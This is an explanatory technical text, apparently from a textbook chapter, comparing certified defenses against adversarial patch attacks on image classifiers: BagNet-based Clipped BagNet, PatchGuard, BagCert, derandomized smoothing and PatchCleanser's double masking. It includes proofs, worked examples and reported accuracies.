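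A 3×3 filter widens the receptive field more at depths of the network where the cells are farther apart. The smallest BagNet has receptive fields of 9×9 pixels. Adding a 3×3 filter where cells are four pixels apart widens them to 17×17, and adding another where cells are eight pixels apart widens them to 33×33.

BagNet averages its local votes, so it ignores where in the image each detail appears. Even so, with 17-pixel fields, its five highest-ranked labels included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the level of the early deep network AlexNet. With 33-pixel fields, the figure was 87.6%. BagNet relies on some odd details, and often recognizes the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

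### How many features can a patch reach?

Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of a receptive field and s the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. As with the columns of derandomized smoothing, a receptive field overlaps the patch along one axis if it starts at any of p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. Receptive fields start only every s pixels, so the number that overlap the patch is at most

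w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The same limit applies along the other axis, so all corrupted features lie inside one window of w×w features.

BagNet-17 has a 17-pixel receptive field and a stride of 8, so for a 32-pixel patch, w = ⌈(32 + 17 − 1)/8⌉ = 6. A 224×224 photograph gives 26×26 features, of which the patch can corrupt a 6×6 block, or 36 of 676 (about 5%). The patch cannot change the other 640. A 192-pixel patch would give w = 26 and reach every feature.

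### Clipped BagNet: a limit on each vote

Zhanyuan Zhang and three co-authors proposed Clipped BagNet in 2020. As Xiang and colleagues describe it in the PatchGuard paper, the defense replaces every local logit u with

tanh(0.05u − 1)

and then adds up the results. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve whose values stay between −1 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, a logit of 20 becomes 0 and a logit of 60 becomes 0.96. A logit of a million still counts for no more than 1.

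Suppose the patch corrupts k features. At worst, each contributes −1 to the true class and +1 to a rival, so together they favour the rival by at most 2k. If the true class leads every rival by more than 2k among the unaffected features, no patch at that position can change the label. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, k is 36, so the lead must exceed 72.

Brendel and Bethge had already found that BagNet loses little accuracy without the exact values of its logits. They replaced each local logit with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a well-chosen threshold, the 33-pixel network's top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

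Clipping therefore reduces clean accuracy only slightly, but the certificate is weak. With a patch covering 2% of an ImageNette image, Clipped BagNet had 94.9% clean accuracy and 60.9% certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues point out that the corrupted values stay in the sum. Each can still count as much as the strongest clean vote, so the clean votes for the true class must outweigh all of them.

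### PatchGuard: removing the most suspicious window

PatchGuard's aggregation method, robust masking, tries to take the corrupted values out of the sum. It treats each class separately:

1. Take the local logits for the class and set the negative ones to zero. The remaining values are the evidence for the class.
2. Slide a w×w window over the grid of features and find the position that contains the most evidence.
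3. Remove the features in that window and add up the rest.

The class with the largest remaining sum becomes the label. Different classes can lose different windows.

Setting negative logits to zero blocks an attacker who could otherwise use very negative values to cancel the true class's evidence. This lowers BagNet-17's accuracy on ImageNette only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

The third step has an optional threshold T between 0 and 1. The defense removes the heaviest window only if it holds more than a fraction T of the class's total evidence. The default, T = 0, removes the heaviest window from every class with any evidence, whether or not the image contains a patch.

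An attacker has to concentrate a lot of evidence for a wrong class in a small window, which makes the defense likely to remove that window. Putting less evidence in the window may avoid removal, but then the wrong class gains little.

### The bound on a wrong class

This trade-off leads to a proof. Take one possible position of the corrupted window and one wrong class. Let t be the evidence for that class outside the window, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence inside, which the attacker chooses. If the window that the defense removes contains evidence e′, the class ends with a score of

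S = t + e − e′

There are four cases.

| What the defense removes | What follows | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the corrupted window | e′ = e | S = t |
| A window that doesn't touch the corrupted one | e′ ≥ e, because the defense removes the heaviest window | S ≤ t |
| A window that partly overlaps the corrupted one | e′ ≥ e, for the same reason | S ≤ t |
| Nothing | e/(t + e) ≤ T, because no window exceeded the threshold | S ≤ t/(1 − T) |

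In the last case, the inequality rearranges to e ≤ tT/(1 − T), and adding t gives the bound. So for any T below 1, the wrong class's score is at most t/(1 − T). With the default T = 0, the bound is t, so no patch can raise a wrong class's score above the evidence that class already has in the rest of the image.

### The certification test

The proof also needs a lower bound on the true class's score. With T = 0, the attacker can do no better than set all of that class's evidence in the corrupted window to zero. The final score is the smallest sum left after removing one window, and raising a value inside the patch cannot lower any of those sums.

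The defense then removes the heaviest remaining window, so the true class can lose two windows, one to the attacker and one to the defense.

PatchGuard calculates both bounds for every position of the corrupted window. It certifies the image if, at every position, the true class's lower bound is at least as high as every wrong class's upper bound.

A small example has eight features in a row, a window two features wide, T = 0 and one wrong class. The clean evidence is 2, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2 for the true class and 1, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 for the wrong class.

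| Corrupted features | True class outside them | Heaviest remaining window | True class, at least | Wrong class, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 18 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 and 6 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 and 7 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 7 and 8 | 22 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The true class wins in every row, so the image is certified. The closest case is a patch over features 4 and 5. If the attacker gives the wrong class a million units of evidence there, the defense removes those two features and the wrong class keeps 10 units. A more careful attacker could give features 4 and 5 values of 2 and 3, so that their window holds no more evidence than the clean window over features 2 and 3. The wrong class then has 15 units in total, but the defense removes a window containing 5 and again leaves 10.

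The same bounds can certify top-k predictions. At each window position, Xiang and colleagues count the wrong classes whose upper bound exceeds the true class's lower bound. If the count is below k at every position, the true class must stay in the top k. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 certifies 26.0% of images for the top label and 52.9% for the top five.

### What PatchGuard's settings change

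Xiang and colleagues varied the threshold with BagNet-17 on ImageNette and a 2% patch.

| Threshold T | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% |

The bound t/(1 − T) explains the steep fall. An attacker may be able to multiply the wrong class's outside evidence by 2.5 at T = 0.6, and by 5 at T = 0.8, without triggering a removal. At T = 1 the defense never removes anything, so there is no bound.

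Always removing a window lowers clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, because most images contain more evidence than the network needs. BagNet-17 misclassified 4.1% of ImageNette images with all features present. When Xiang and colleagues removed each possible 6×6 window in turn, 7.3% of images had at least one window whose removal gave a wrong label.

The best receptive field size is less obvious. The figures below are also for ImageNette, and the clean accuracy and number of corrupted features are for the 2% patch.

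| Network | Features a patch can corrupt | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 64 of 576 (11%) | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 36 of 676 (5%) | 95.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 25 of 729 (3%) | 91.8% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

Wider receptive fields raise clean accuracy because each feature draws on more of the image, but they also let a patch corrupt a larger share of the features. On ImageNette, the two effects nearly cancel between 17 and 33 pixels, while a 9-pixel receptive field is too narrow.

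On CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to 192×192 pixels, the best receptive field width depends more on the patch size. Against a 2×2 patch (measured on the original image), BagNet-17 certified the most images, 63.8%. Against an 8×8 patch, BagNet-9 certified 37.5%, compared with 26.8% for BagNet-17 and 20.6% for BagNet-33. But BagNet-9 had the lowest clean accuracy, at 75.0%. BagNet-17 reached 83.3% and BagNet-33 reached 87.9%.

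Certified accuracy also depends on the form of the local votes. On ImageNette with a 2% patch, it was 86.7% with logits, 77.9% with softmax confidences and 74.1% when each feature voted for a single label. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to BagNet being trained to classify by averaging logits.

PatchGuard also adapts the training to the defense. After ordinary training, the network makes another 20 passes through the data, with each image missing the 6×6 window that holds the most evidence for the true class. This teaches the network to gather evidence from more of the image. On ImageNet, the extra training raised certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 13.3% to 26.0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% in the same comparison, so the extra training seems to account for more of PatchGuard's lead than the masking does.

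### BagCert: votes of zero or one

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained a network directly on a certificate's margin. Their defense, BagCert, uses a ResNet with mostly 1×1 filters, much like BagNet. The network scores every class in each region. A step function turns each score into a vote of 1 if it is zero or more and 0 if it is negative, so a region can vote for several classes or for none. BagCert returns the class with the most votes.

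A corrupted region can do no worse than withhold its vote from the true class and give one to a rival. Let R be the number of regions the patch can reach. BagCert has two tests for a certificate, and an image has to pass the chosen test against every rival:

- The coarse test requires the true class to lead by more than 2R votes in the whole image.
- The fine test requires it, for each patch position, to lead by more than R votes among the regions outside the patch's reach.

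The coarse test, from derandomized smoothing, allows for a loss of two votes per region. The fine test uses the actual votes. The attacker gains nothing by corrupting a region that already favours the rival class.

Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with a patch that can reach three regions. The true class leads by 5 votes overall, which is too few for the coarse test because 5 is less than 2 × 3. Of that lead, 4 votes come from outside the patch's reach and 1 from inside. In the worst case, the patch changes the lead inside from 1 to −3. The true class still wins by 4 − 3 = 1, so the fine test certifies the image.

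Any image that passes the coarse test also passes the fine one, so switching to the fine test cannot lower certified accuracy. On ImageNet, the switch raised the same network's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was about three points. The ImageNet network has 17-pixel receptive fields and a stride of 4, so a 32-pixel patch can reach 12×12 = 144 of the 3,136 regions. The coarse test therefore requires an overall lead of more than 288 votes, while the fine test requires a lead of more than 144 votes among the 2,992 regions the patch cannot reach.

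The fine test adds up the votes for every patch position, and a table of running totals makes this fast. Each entry holds the sum of all votes above and to the left of it, so four entries give the sum in any rectangle. This shortcut doesn't work for irregular patch shapes, so the coarse test remains useful when the threat model includes many of them.

### Training on the certificate's margin

BagCert's training loss comes from the coarse test. If the true class leads its strongest rival by L votes, the test certifies the image against any patch that reaches fewer than L/2 regions. Suppose that a patch may reach anything from 0 to R_max regions, with every number equally likely. The test then fails for a share 1 − L/(2R_max) of patch sizes, and that share drops to zero once L reaches 2R_max. Reducing it means increasing the lead up to a cap, so the loss is

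loss = −min(L/N, M),  M = 2R_max/N

where N is the number of regions. Once an image's average lead reaches M, training stops trying to increase it and concentrates on other images.

M sets the largest patch that training prepares for. With M = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where N is 1,024, R_max is 256 regions. A 10×10 patch affects that many if the receptive fields are 7 pixels wide. A network with these settings had 86% clean accuracy and certified 60% of images against a 5×5 patch. Smaller values of M generally gave higher clean accuracy.

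The step function makes training difficult because it is flat everywhere except at zero, so small changes in the weights usually leave the votes unchanged. Metzen and Yatsura keep the step to calculate votes but use the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, to adjust the weights. When they also used the sigmoid to calculate votes, training was unstable and four of five runs ended at chance level. Training with softmax votes was reliable but gave lower accuracy, probably because softmax makes each region divide one vote among the classes even when the region is ambiguous.

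With ImageNet's many classes, training tended to settle on nearly identical votes everywhere, so for this dataset Metzen and Yatsura also added a loss term that rewards a clear winner.

BagCert beat every earlier defense in the BagCert paper's ImageNet comparison, but that comparison used a May 2020 draft of PatchGuard. The later version of PatchGuard certifies 26.0% of images, about three percentage points more than BagCert.

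### Room for improvement

All three certificates assume that the attacker fully controls every feature whose receptive field touches the patch, but real patches have less influence. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert, the patches usually flipped votes near the centre of the region they could affect, but did so much less often near its edge, where a receptive field overlaps only a small part of the patch. The effect seemed stronger for wider receptive fields, so certified accuracy may understate the robustness of those networks the most.

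Better aggregation and training have since raised BagNet's certified accuracy. In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained BagNet-17 with random masks over its features and a newer training recipe, then applied PatchCleanser's double masking to the grid of features instead of the image. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from PatchGuard's 26.0% to 44.1%, and clean accuracy from 54.6% to 65.4%. Widening the receptive fields to 33 and 45 pixels raised clean accuracy further, to 70.8% and 72.4%, but lowered certified accuracy to 42.2% and 34.9%.

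## If PatchGuard and derandomized smoothing both add up local votes, where do they differ?

Xiang and colleagues present PatchGuard as a general framework with two replaceable parts: a source of local votes that each depend on a small region of the image, and a rule for secure aggregation. They argue that derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet are special cases of it. Levine and Feizi accept part of this argument. They credit PatchGuard with a tighter certificate than their own and describe Clipped BagNet as similar to block smoothing.

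### Settings that turn one defense into another

PatchGuard adds up the votes without masking any when its threshold T is set to 1. It then becomes one of the other two defenses, depending on the kind of votes it adds.

| Setting | PatchGuard (default) | Clipped BagNet | Derandomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of votes | BagNet | BagNet | any network, run on ablated views |
| Form of each vote | logits | logits | one label |
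| Limit on each value | negative values become 0 | tanh(0.05u − 1) | already 0 or 1 |
| Threshold T | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These settings reproduce the two older classifiers, but PatchGuard's proof does not cover them because it gives no bound at T = 1. Clipped BagNet and derandomized smoothing can still be certified, because no single vote can exceed a fixed size. PatchGuard's default sets no upper limit on a vote and instead relies on removing the window that contains the corrupted votes.

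The table also describes only the simplest version of derandomized smoothing. The version with a confidence threshold, where a view can abstain or vote for several classes, needs votes more like BagCert's.

### Is an ablated view a receptive field?

For counting corrupted votes, each column in derandomized smoothing acts as one of PatchGuard's receptive fields. In a 299-pixel ImageNet photograph, a column 25 pixels wide corresponds to a receptive field of 25×299 pixels, and neighbouring columns start one pixel apart. With a 42-pixel patch, PatchGuard's formula gives ⌈(42 + 25 − 1)/1⌉ = 66 corrupted votes, the same number as in the proof for derandomized smoothing.

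An experiment by Metzen and Yatsura suggests that the similarity goes further. They compared BagCert with block smoothing on CIFAR-10, using the plain margin test for both. The two defenses offered nearly the same trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, even though their networks and training methods were very different. Metzen and Yatsura guessed that both were close to the best this test allows.

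BagNet produces every vote in one run but restricts the network's design, while ablation leaves the design open but needs a run for each vote. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues group both approaches in one family and say its strength is efficiency. But they also list vision transformers with ablation among the defenses that need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network.

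Training differs too. BagNet learns to classify from the average of all its logits, while the base classifier in derandomized smoothing learns to classify from a single ablated view. As a result, they work best with different forms of vote. The figures below are certified accuracies with robust masking, against a 2% patch on ImageNette and a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10.

| Form of vote | BagNet-17, ImageNette | Ablated ResNet-50, ImageNette | BagNet-17, CIFAR-10 | Ablated ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
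|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 86.7% | 68.9% | 47.3% | 39.0% |
| Confidences | 77.9% | 79.9% | 38.0% | 57.7% |
| Single labels | 74.1% | 79.4% | 34.6% | 56.8% |

Logits are the best choice for BagNet and the worst for the ablated networks. Training an ablated network doesn't put the logits of different views on a common scale, so a few views with large logits can probably distort the sum.

PatchGuard's adversarial training, which adds extra passes with part of the evidence missing, also requires all the votes at once. BagNet produces them in a single run. Xiang and colleagues could not use this training with ablation because computing every ablated view at every training step would take too much computation.

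### Twelve votes under three rules

Counting by position, as BagCert's fine test does, already certifies more images than the plain margin rule. A row of twelve votes shows what masking can add:

A A B A A B A A C A A B

The true class is A, and a patch can corrupt any three neighbouring votes.

| Rule | Worst case | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain margin | A leads 8 to 3, but needs a lead of at least 6 | no |
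| Counting by position | A and B tie at 6 votes each | only if A is sure to win ties |
| Robust masking | A keeps at least 4 votes and B at most 3 | yes |

The tie arises when the patch covers votes 7 to 9, which are A, A and C. The attacker turns all three into B, and the row becomes

A A B A A B B B B A A B

For each class, robust masking now removes the three neighbouring votes that add most to that class's count. B loses three votes and keeps three. No three neighbouring votes include more than two for A, so A loses two and keeps four.

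The certificate must also hold for every other patch. Wherever the patch lies, it covers exactly two votes for A and leaves six. The mask can remove at most two more, so A keeps at least four. By PatchGuard's proof, B cannot end with more votes than it has outside the patch, which is at most three. C never has more than one.

A general comparison of the two tests shows when masking helps. For a given patch position, let a and b be the votes for the true class and a rival outside the patch's reach, and let w be the number of votes the patch can corrupt. Let h be the largest number of true-class votes that the mask could remove from the rest. The tests are

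counting by position: a − w > b

robust masking: a − h ≥ b

If every vote is 0 or 1, h cannot exceed w, so masking certifies every image that counting by position certifies. Apart from ties, it certifies more only when h is smaller than w. In the example, w is 3 but h is only 2, because votes for other classes interrupt every run of A's.

Such interruptions may be uncommon in practice, since neighbouring columns tend to get the same label. If 66 neighbouring columns outside the patch's reach all vote for the true class, then h equals w and masking helps only in a tie.

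Masking can also change the label of an unattacked image, because a class whose evidence is concentrated in one place loses more of it than a class whose evidence is scattered. The defender has to choose the mask size before classifying any image. In derandomized smoothing, the patch size affects only the certificate, not the votes or the winning label.

### What the rule adds on real images

Xiang and colleagues tested different rules on the same kinds of network, which helps separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the votes. These are their results for a 2% patch on ImageNet.

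| Source of votes | Aggregation rule | Adversarial training? | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated ResNet-50 | majority vote, plain margin | no | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Ablated ResNet-50 | robust masking | no | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| BagNet | tanh clipping | no | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| BagNet | robust masking | no | 54.4% | 13.3% |
| BagNet | robust masking | yes | 54.6% | 26.0% |

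On the ablated network, robust masking raises certified accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. That gain also reflects two other changes, since PatchGuard checks each patch position separately and adds up confidences instead of labels. Switching from labels to confidences seems to matter about as much as the other changes combined. Against a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, masking with single labels raises certified accuracy from 56.2% to 56.8%, and masking with confidences raises it to 57.7%.

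On BagNet, replacing clipping with masking adds about 6 points even without adversarial training. One plausible reason masking helps more here is that BagNet's votes have no natural upper limit. Clipping bounds them by compressing every vote, including clean ones, which lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points compared with masking. An ablated network's single-label votes are already 0 or 1, so they need no compression.

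*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* provides a cleaner test of masking. It applies masking to an ablated vision transformer and compares the result with counting by position on the same votes. The patch covers 2% of the image for ImageNet and 2.4% for traffic signs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without masking | Clean accuracy with masking | Certified accuracy without masking | Certified accuracy with masking |
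|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.3% | 68.9% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| German traffic signs | 73.0% | 68.9% | 30.1% | 31.5% |

On ImageNet, masking raises certified accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points. On traffic signs, it lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises certified accuracy.

Counting by position seems to help about as much as masking. Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% of ImageNet images with the same type of transformer, the same column width and the plain margin rule. They trained their network separately, so some of the difference between 38.3% and 41.0% may come from training. Still, the two refinements together appear to add about 5 points, while replacing the ResNet-50 in the first row of the earlier table with this transformer, under the same rule, adds about 24.

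### Why the ranking reversed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the PatchGuard experiments, ablation did better on CIFAR-10 and BagNet did better on ImageNet. Much of the CIFAR-10 result is explained by how much of the image each vote is based on. All the figures below use robust masking.

| | BagNet-17 | Ablated ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: original pixels behind each vote | about 8 | 128 |
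| CIFAR-10: votes that a 5×5 patch can corrupt | 36 of 484 (7%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| CIFAR-10: certified accuracy | 47.3% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet: pixels behind each vote | 289 | 7,475 |
| ImageNet: votes that a 2% patch can corrupt | 36 of 676 (5%) | 66 of 299 (22%) |
| ImageNet: certified accuracy | 26.0% | 15.7% |

Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images for BagNet adds no detail, so a 17×17 receptive field covers only about 3×3 original pixels. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person often could not recognize anything in a piece that small. They conclude that most local votes are wrong, and that the few correct ones need very large logits for the sum to favor the correct class.

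A classifier that depends on a few strong votes can easily change its prediction when it loses some of them. Limiting BagNet-17's logits to the range from 0 to 15 lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points on ImageNette but by 12.1 points on CIFAR-10. Removing features also does more harm on CIFAR-10, where the network mislabels 14.6% of images with every feature present and 27.0% with at least one of the possible 6×6 windows removed. The rise on ImageNette is much smaller.

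Small receptive fields can work well on CIFAR-10, so the problem is using a network designed for large photographs. BagCert processes the images at their original size, so each vote from a 7×7 receptive field uses 49 original pixels instead of about 8. Its certified accuracy is 60%, slightly higher than the ablated ResNet's.

On ImageNet, the 17×17 squares that BagNet classifies contain a recognizable detail more often than columns do, and a patch can corrupt only 5% of BagNet's votes. A column shows far more of the photograph, but the ResNet that classifies columns often fails to identify the right class among 1,000, and a patch can affect more than a fifth of the columns.

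BagNet's lead on ImageNet depended on adversarial training. Without it, BagNet with robust masking certified 13.3% of images, compared with 15.7% for the ablated ResNet. On the ten classes of ImageNette, BagNet led even without adversarial training, 83.8% to 79.9%.

Salman and colleagues also greatly improved the ablated ResNet by keeping the best version of the network from training instead of the last one. Their ResNet-50 certified 18.3% of ImageNet images with the plain margin rule, more than the original network had certified with robust masking.

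## How does PatchCleanser's double masking protect a classifier of any design?

PatchGuard masks local votes, so it needs a network that produces them. PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues presented a year later, masks the image itself. Any classifier can label a masked image, so the defense doesn't need access to the network's features and doesn't limit their receptive fields.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser uses a covering mask set. For any allowed patch, at least one mask in the set hides it completely. The standard set has 36 square masks. The defense makes 36 copies of the image, puts a different mask on each and runs the base classifier on each copy. At least one copy contains none of the patch, and its label is probably right.

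The defender doesn't know which copy that is. For most patch positions, only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch, so the attacker can influence the other 35 labels and would easily win a majority vote. Trusting any label that differs from the majority isn't safe either, because a patch can produce several different wrong labels, and on an unattacked image a different label may only mean that the mask hid something important. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defense, raises an alarm when labels disagree. PatchCleanser instead uses a second round of masks to choose between them.

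### Two rounds and three exits

The algorithm can return a label at three points:

1. Label the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. If all the resulting labels agree, return that label.
3. If no dissenting label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

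The second masks include the first mask, and applying that mask again changes nothing. So if all the second-round labels agree, they match the dissenting label.

Suppose there are four masks, A to D, and a photograph of a dog carries a patch that only mask C hides completely. In the first round, the classifier predicts "cat" with mask A or B, "dog" with C and "fox" with D. The most common label is "cat", so the defense tests C and D, the masks that led to other labels.

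| First mask | Plus A | Plus B | Plus C | Plus D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | dog | dog | dog | dog | return "dog" |
| D | fox | fox | dog | fox | discard "fox" |

Mask C already covers the patch, so a second mask only hides a little more of the dog. Mask D leaves the patch visible, and the label changes when mask C is added and covers the patch.

### The proof, one exit at a time

The certificate depends on two-mask correctness, the condition that the base classifier F gives the true label y to the clean image x under every pair of masks from the covering set M:

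F(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all m₁ and m₂ in M

Each mask is a grid with zeros where it hides the image and ones elsewhere. A pair may contain the same mask twice, so the classifier must also classify the image correctly under each mask alone.

Let x′ be the image after an attacker has added a patch, and let m* be a mask that hides the whole patch. The two images differ only under the patch, so they look the same once m* is in place:

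x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*

They still look the same after adding any second mask m. Two-mask correctness then gives

F(x′ ⊙ m* ⊙ m) = F(x ⊙ m* ⊙ m) = y for every m in M

In other words, the label is right whenever m* is one of the two masks. This rules out a wrong label at each exit:

- **All labels agree.** The first round includes m*, which gives y. If all the labels agree, they must all be y.
- **A dissenting label passes the test.** Call its mask d. The second masks include m*, and F(x′ ⊙ d ⊙ m*) = y. Since all the second-round labels agree, they are all y. This holds whether or not d itself hides the patch.
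- **The defense returns the majority label.** Suppose that label is wrong. In the first round, m* gave y, so it was one of the dissenters. All of its second-round labels are also y, so it would have passed the test and the defense would have stopped at the second exit. This is a contradiction, so the majority label must be y.

The defense always returns some label, so it returns y for every x′ in A(x).

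The proof holds for a base classifier of any design, as it does in derandomized smoothing. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) relies on this to extend double masking to classifiers that label several objects in one image.

The argument needs the second round. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single round, but its proofs concern how the masks cover the patch. They don't explain why the final rule would pick the right label against an attacker who knows the rule. Xiang and colleagues' faster variant, which has the same certificate as the original, keeps a second round.

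They also compared the guarantee with actual attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a vision transformer and a patch prepared on the undefended network. The guarantee covered 63.6% of the images. The defended classifier was correct on 77.2% under an attack with 100 optimization steps at one random position, and on 69.9% under a stronger attack with 200 steps at ten positions. These attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.7% and zero, respectively.

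### How large must the masks be?

In one dimension, let the image be n pixels wide and the patch p pixels wide. Masks of width a start every s pixels.

The first mask covers pixels 0 to a − 1. A patch that sticks out of its right side must reach at least pixel a, so it starts at pixel a − p + 1 or later. The second mask starts at pixel s and hides this patch only if the patch starts at s or later. To leave no gap, a − p + 1 must be at least s, which gives the smallest safe mask:

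a = p + s − 1

A mask of this width hides any patch that starts at one of s consecutive pixels. The patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions in total, so with a budget of k masks the stride must be

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, the stride is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The defense moves the last one back from 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

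In two dimensions, the 6 horizontal and 6 vertical positions give 6 × 6 = 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. These form 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks, and each mask can also pair with itself, for a total of 666. Applying two masks in either order gives the same image, so there is no need to check all 1,296 ordered pairs.

Only the last two masks on each axis overlap enough to hide the same patch. Both cover the patch at five starting positions, 160 to 164, and exactly one mask covers it at each of the other 188. In two dimensions, exactly one mask therefore hides the whole patch at 188² = 35,344 of the 37,249 positions, or about 95%.

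The defender can choose a different budget. These are the results of the same formulas for other numbers of masks.

| Masks per axis | Stride | Mask side | Masks in the set | Share of the image under one mask | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 4 | 32.7% | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 9 | 18.4% | 45 |
| 4 | 49 | 80 | 16 | 12.8% | 136 |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 8.2% | 666 |
| 193 | 1 | 32 | 37,249 | 2.0% | about 694 million |

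With fewer masks, each mask has to be larger, which makes the masked images harder to classify. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.2% with 36 masks and 44.3% with four. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 83.8% to 82.7%. They found that certified accuracy gradually levels off as the number of masks grows, so it makes little sense to use nearly as many masks as in the last row, where each mask is as small as the patch.

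### Three different networks

Xiang and colleagues tested the defense on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. They used a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResMLP, a network with neither convolution nor self-attention.

| Base classifier | Accuracy without the defense | Clean accuracy with the defense | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
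| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |

All three had extra training on images with masked squares, which the proof doesn't require.

The defense lowers each network's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though 22 to 29 percent of images get the right label without a certificate. The network misclassifies such an image under at least one pair of masks, but this rarely changes the final label if the image is unattacked. If a few masks give a wrong label in the first round, the defense returns that label only if the network also predicts it with every second mask added. Otherwise, the defense returns the majority label, which is usually right.

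The defense can still replace a correct label with a wrong one. If one mask hides the object and leaves only grass visible, a second mask elsewhere may not change the classifier's wrong prediction. The wrong label then passes the test, and the defense returns it.

### Unanimity against a vote margin

Derandomized smoothing hides most of each copy of the image but allows some votes to be wrong. With the 19-pixel columns that Salman and colleagues used on 224-pixel images, a 32-pixel patch can affect 50 votes, so the winning class must lead by more than 100. The table compares this with PatchCleanser's standard masks.

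| | Column voting | Double masking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image that the classifier sees | 8.5% | at least 83.7% |
| Labels that determine the certificate | 224 | 666 |
| Wrong labels allowed on the clean image | 61 if all are for one rival | none |
| Copies a patch can affect when the defense runs | 50 of 224 | usually 35 of 36 in the first round |

Column voting can tolerate even more wrong votes if they are for different classes. In the extreme case, 102 correct votes are enough if no other class gets more than one.

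Double masking has no such reserve, so a single failure can let an attack succeed. In the dog example, suppose masks A and C together hide the dog's head and the classifier then labels the image "cat", even without a patch. Mask C still gives "dog" in the first round but fails the second-round test because one of its labels is "cat". Mask D fails too, so the defense returns the majority label, "cat", and the attack succeeds.

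One failing pair can therefore make an attack possible. The attack works only if a patch changes the predictions on most of the other copies. Such a patch may not exist, but certification requires assuming that it does.

The requirement also becomes harder to meet as the number of pairs grows. If each of the 666 labels had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, almost half of all images would fail. Real errors aren't independent, because they tend to cluster in images that are hard to classify or have one crucial detail.

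Even so, unanimous predictions on nearly complete images seem easier to achieve than a large voting margin on narrow strips. With transformers of similar size, PatchCleanser reaches 62.1% on ImageNet and column voting reaches 38.3%, although differences in training may explain some of the gap.

### Which images lose their certificate?

Double masking tends to fail when the masks hide whatever identifies the object. The standard masks are twice as wide as the patch, and two neighbouring masks can together hide a 97×64-pixel area. An object that fits inside this area may disappear. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet is generally higher for images with larger objects.

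Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, distinguish images where the masks completely hide the object from images where useful clues remain visible but the classifier still errs. Better training can help with the second kind. The first kind can't be certified with the same masks unless the background is enough to identify the object.

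Classifying a large object can also depend on a small detail. Traffic signs are an extreme case, because the digits or symbol in the middle often determine the class. If a mask covers the digits, a 30 speed limit sign looks like a 50 or 80 sign. Saxena and colleagues measured how often a small, normally trained convolutional network misread German signs under a single mask. The error was about 3% with the mask at the border but 50% to 59% with any of the four central masks.

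The network labelled 93.8% of unattacked signs correctly with the defense in place. But only 1.7% of the signs got a certificate, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs did. Double masking also lowered the network's accuracy on signs with actual patches from 76.1% to 72.8%, because the network made too many mistakes on masked signs.

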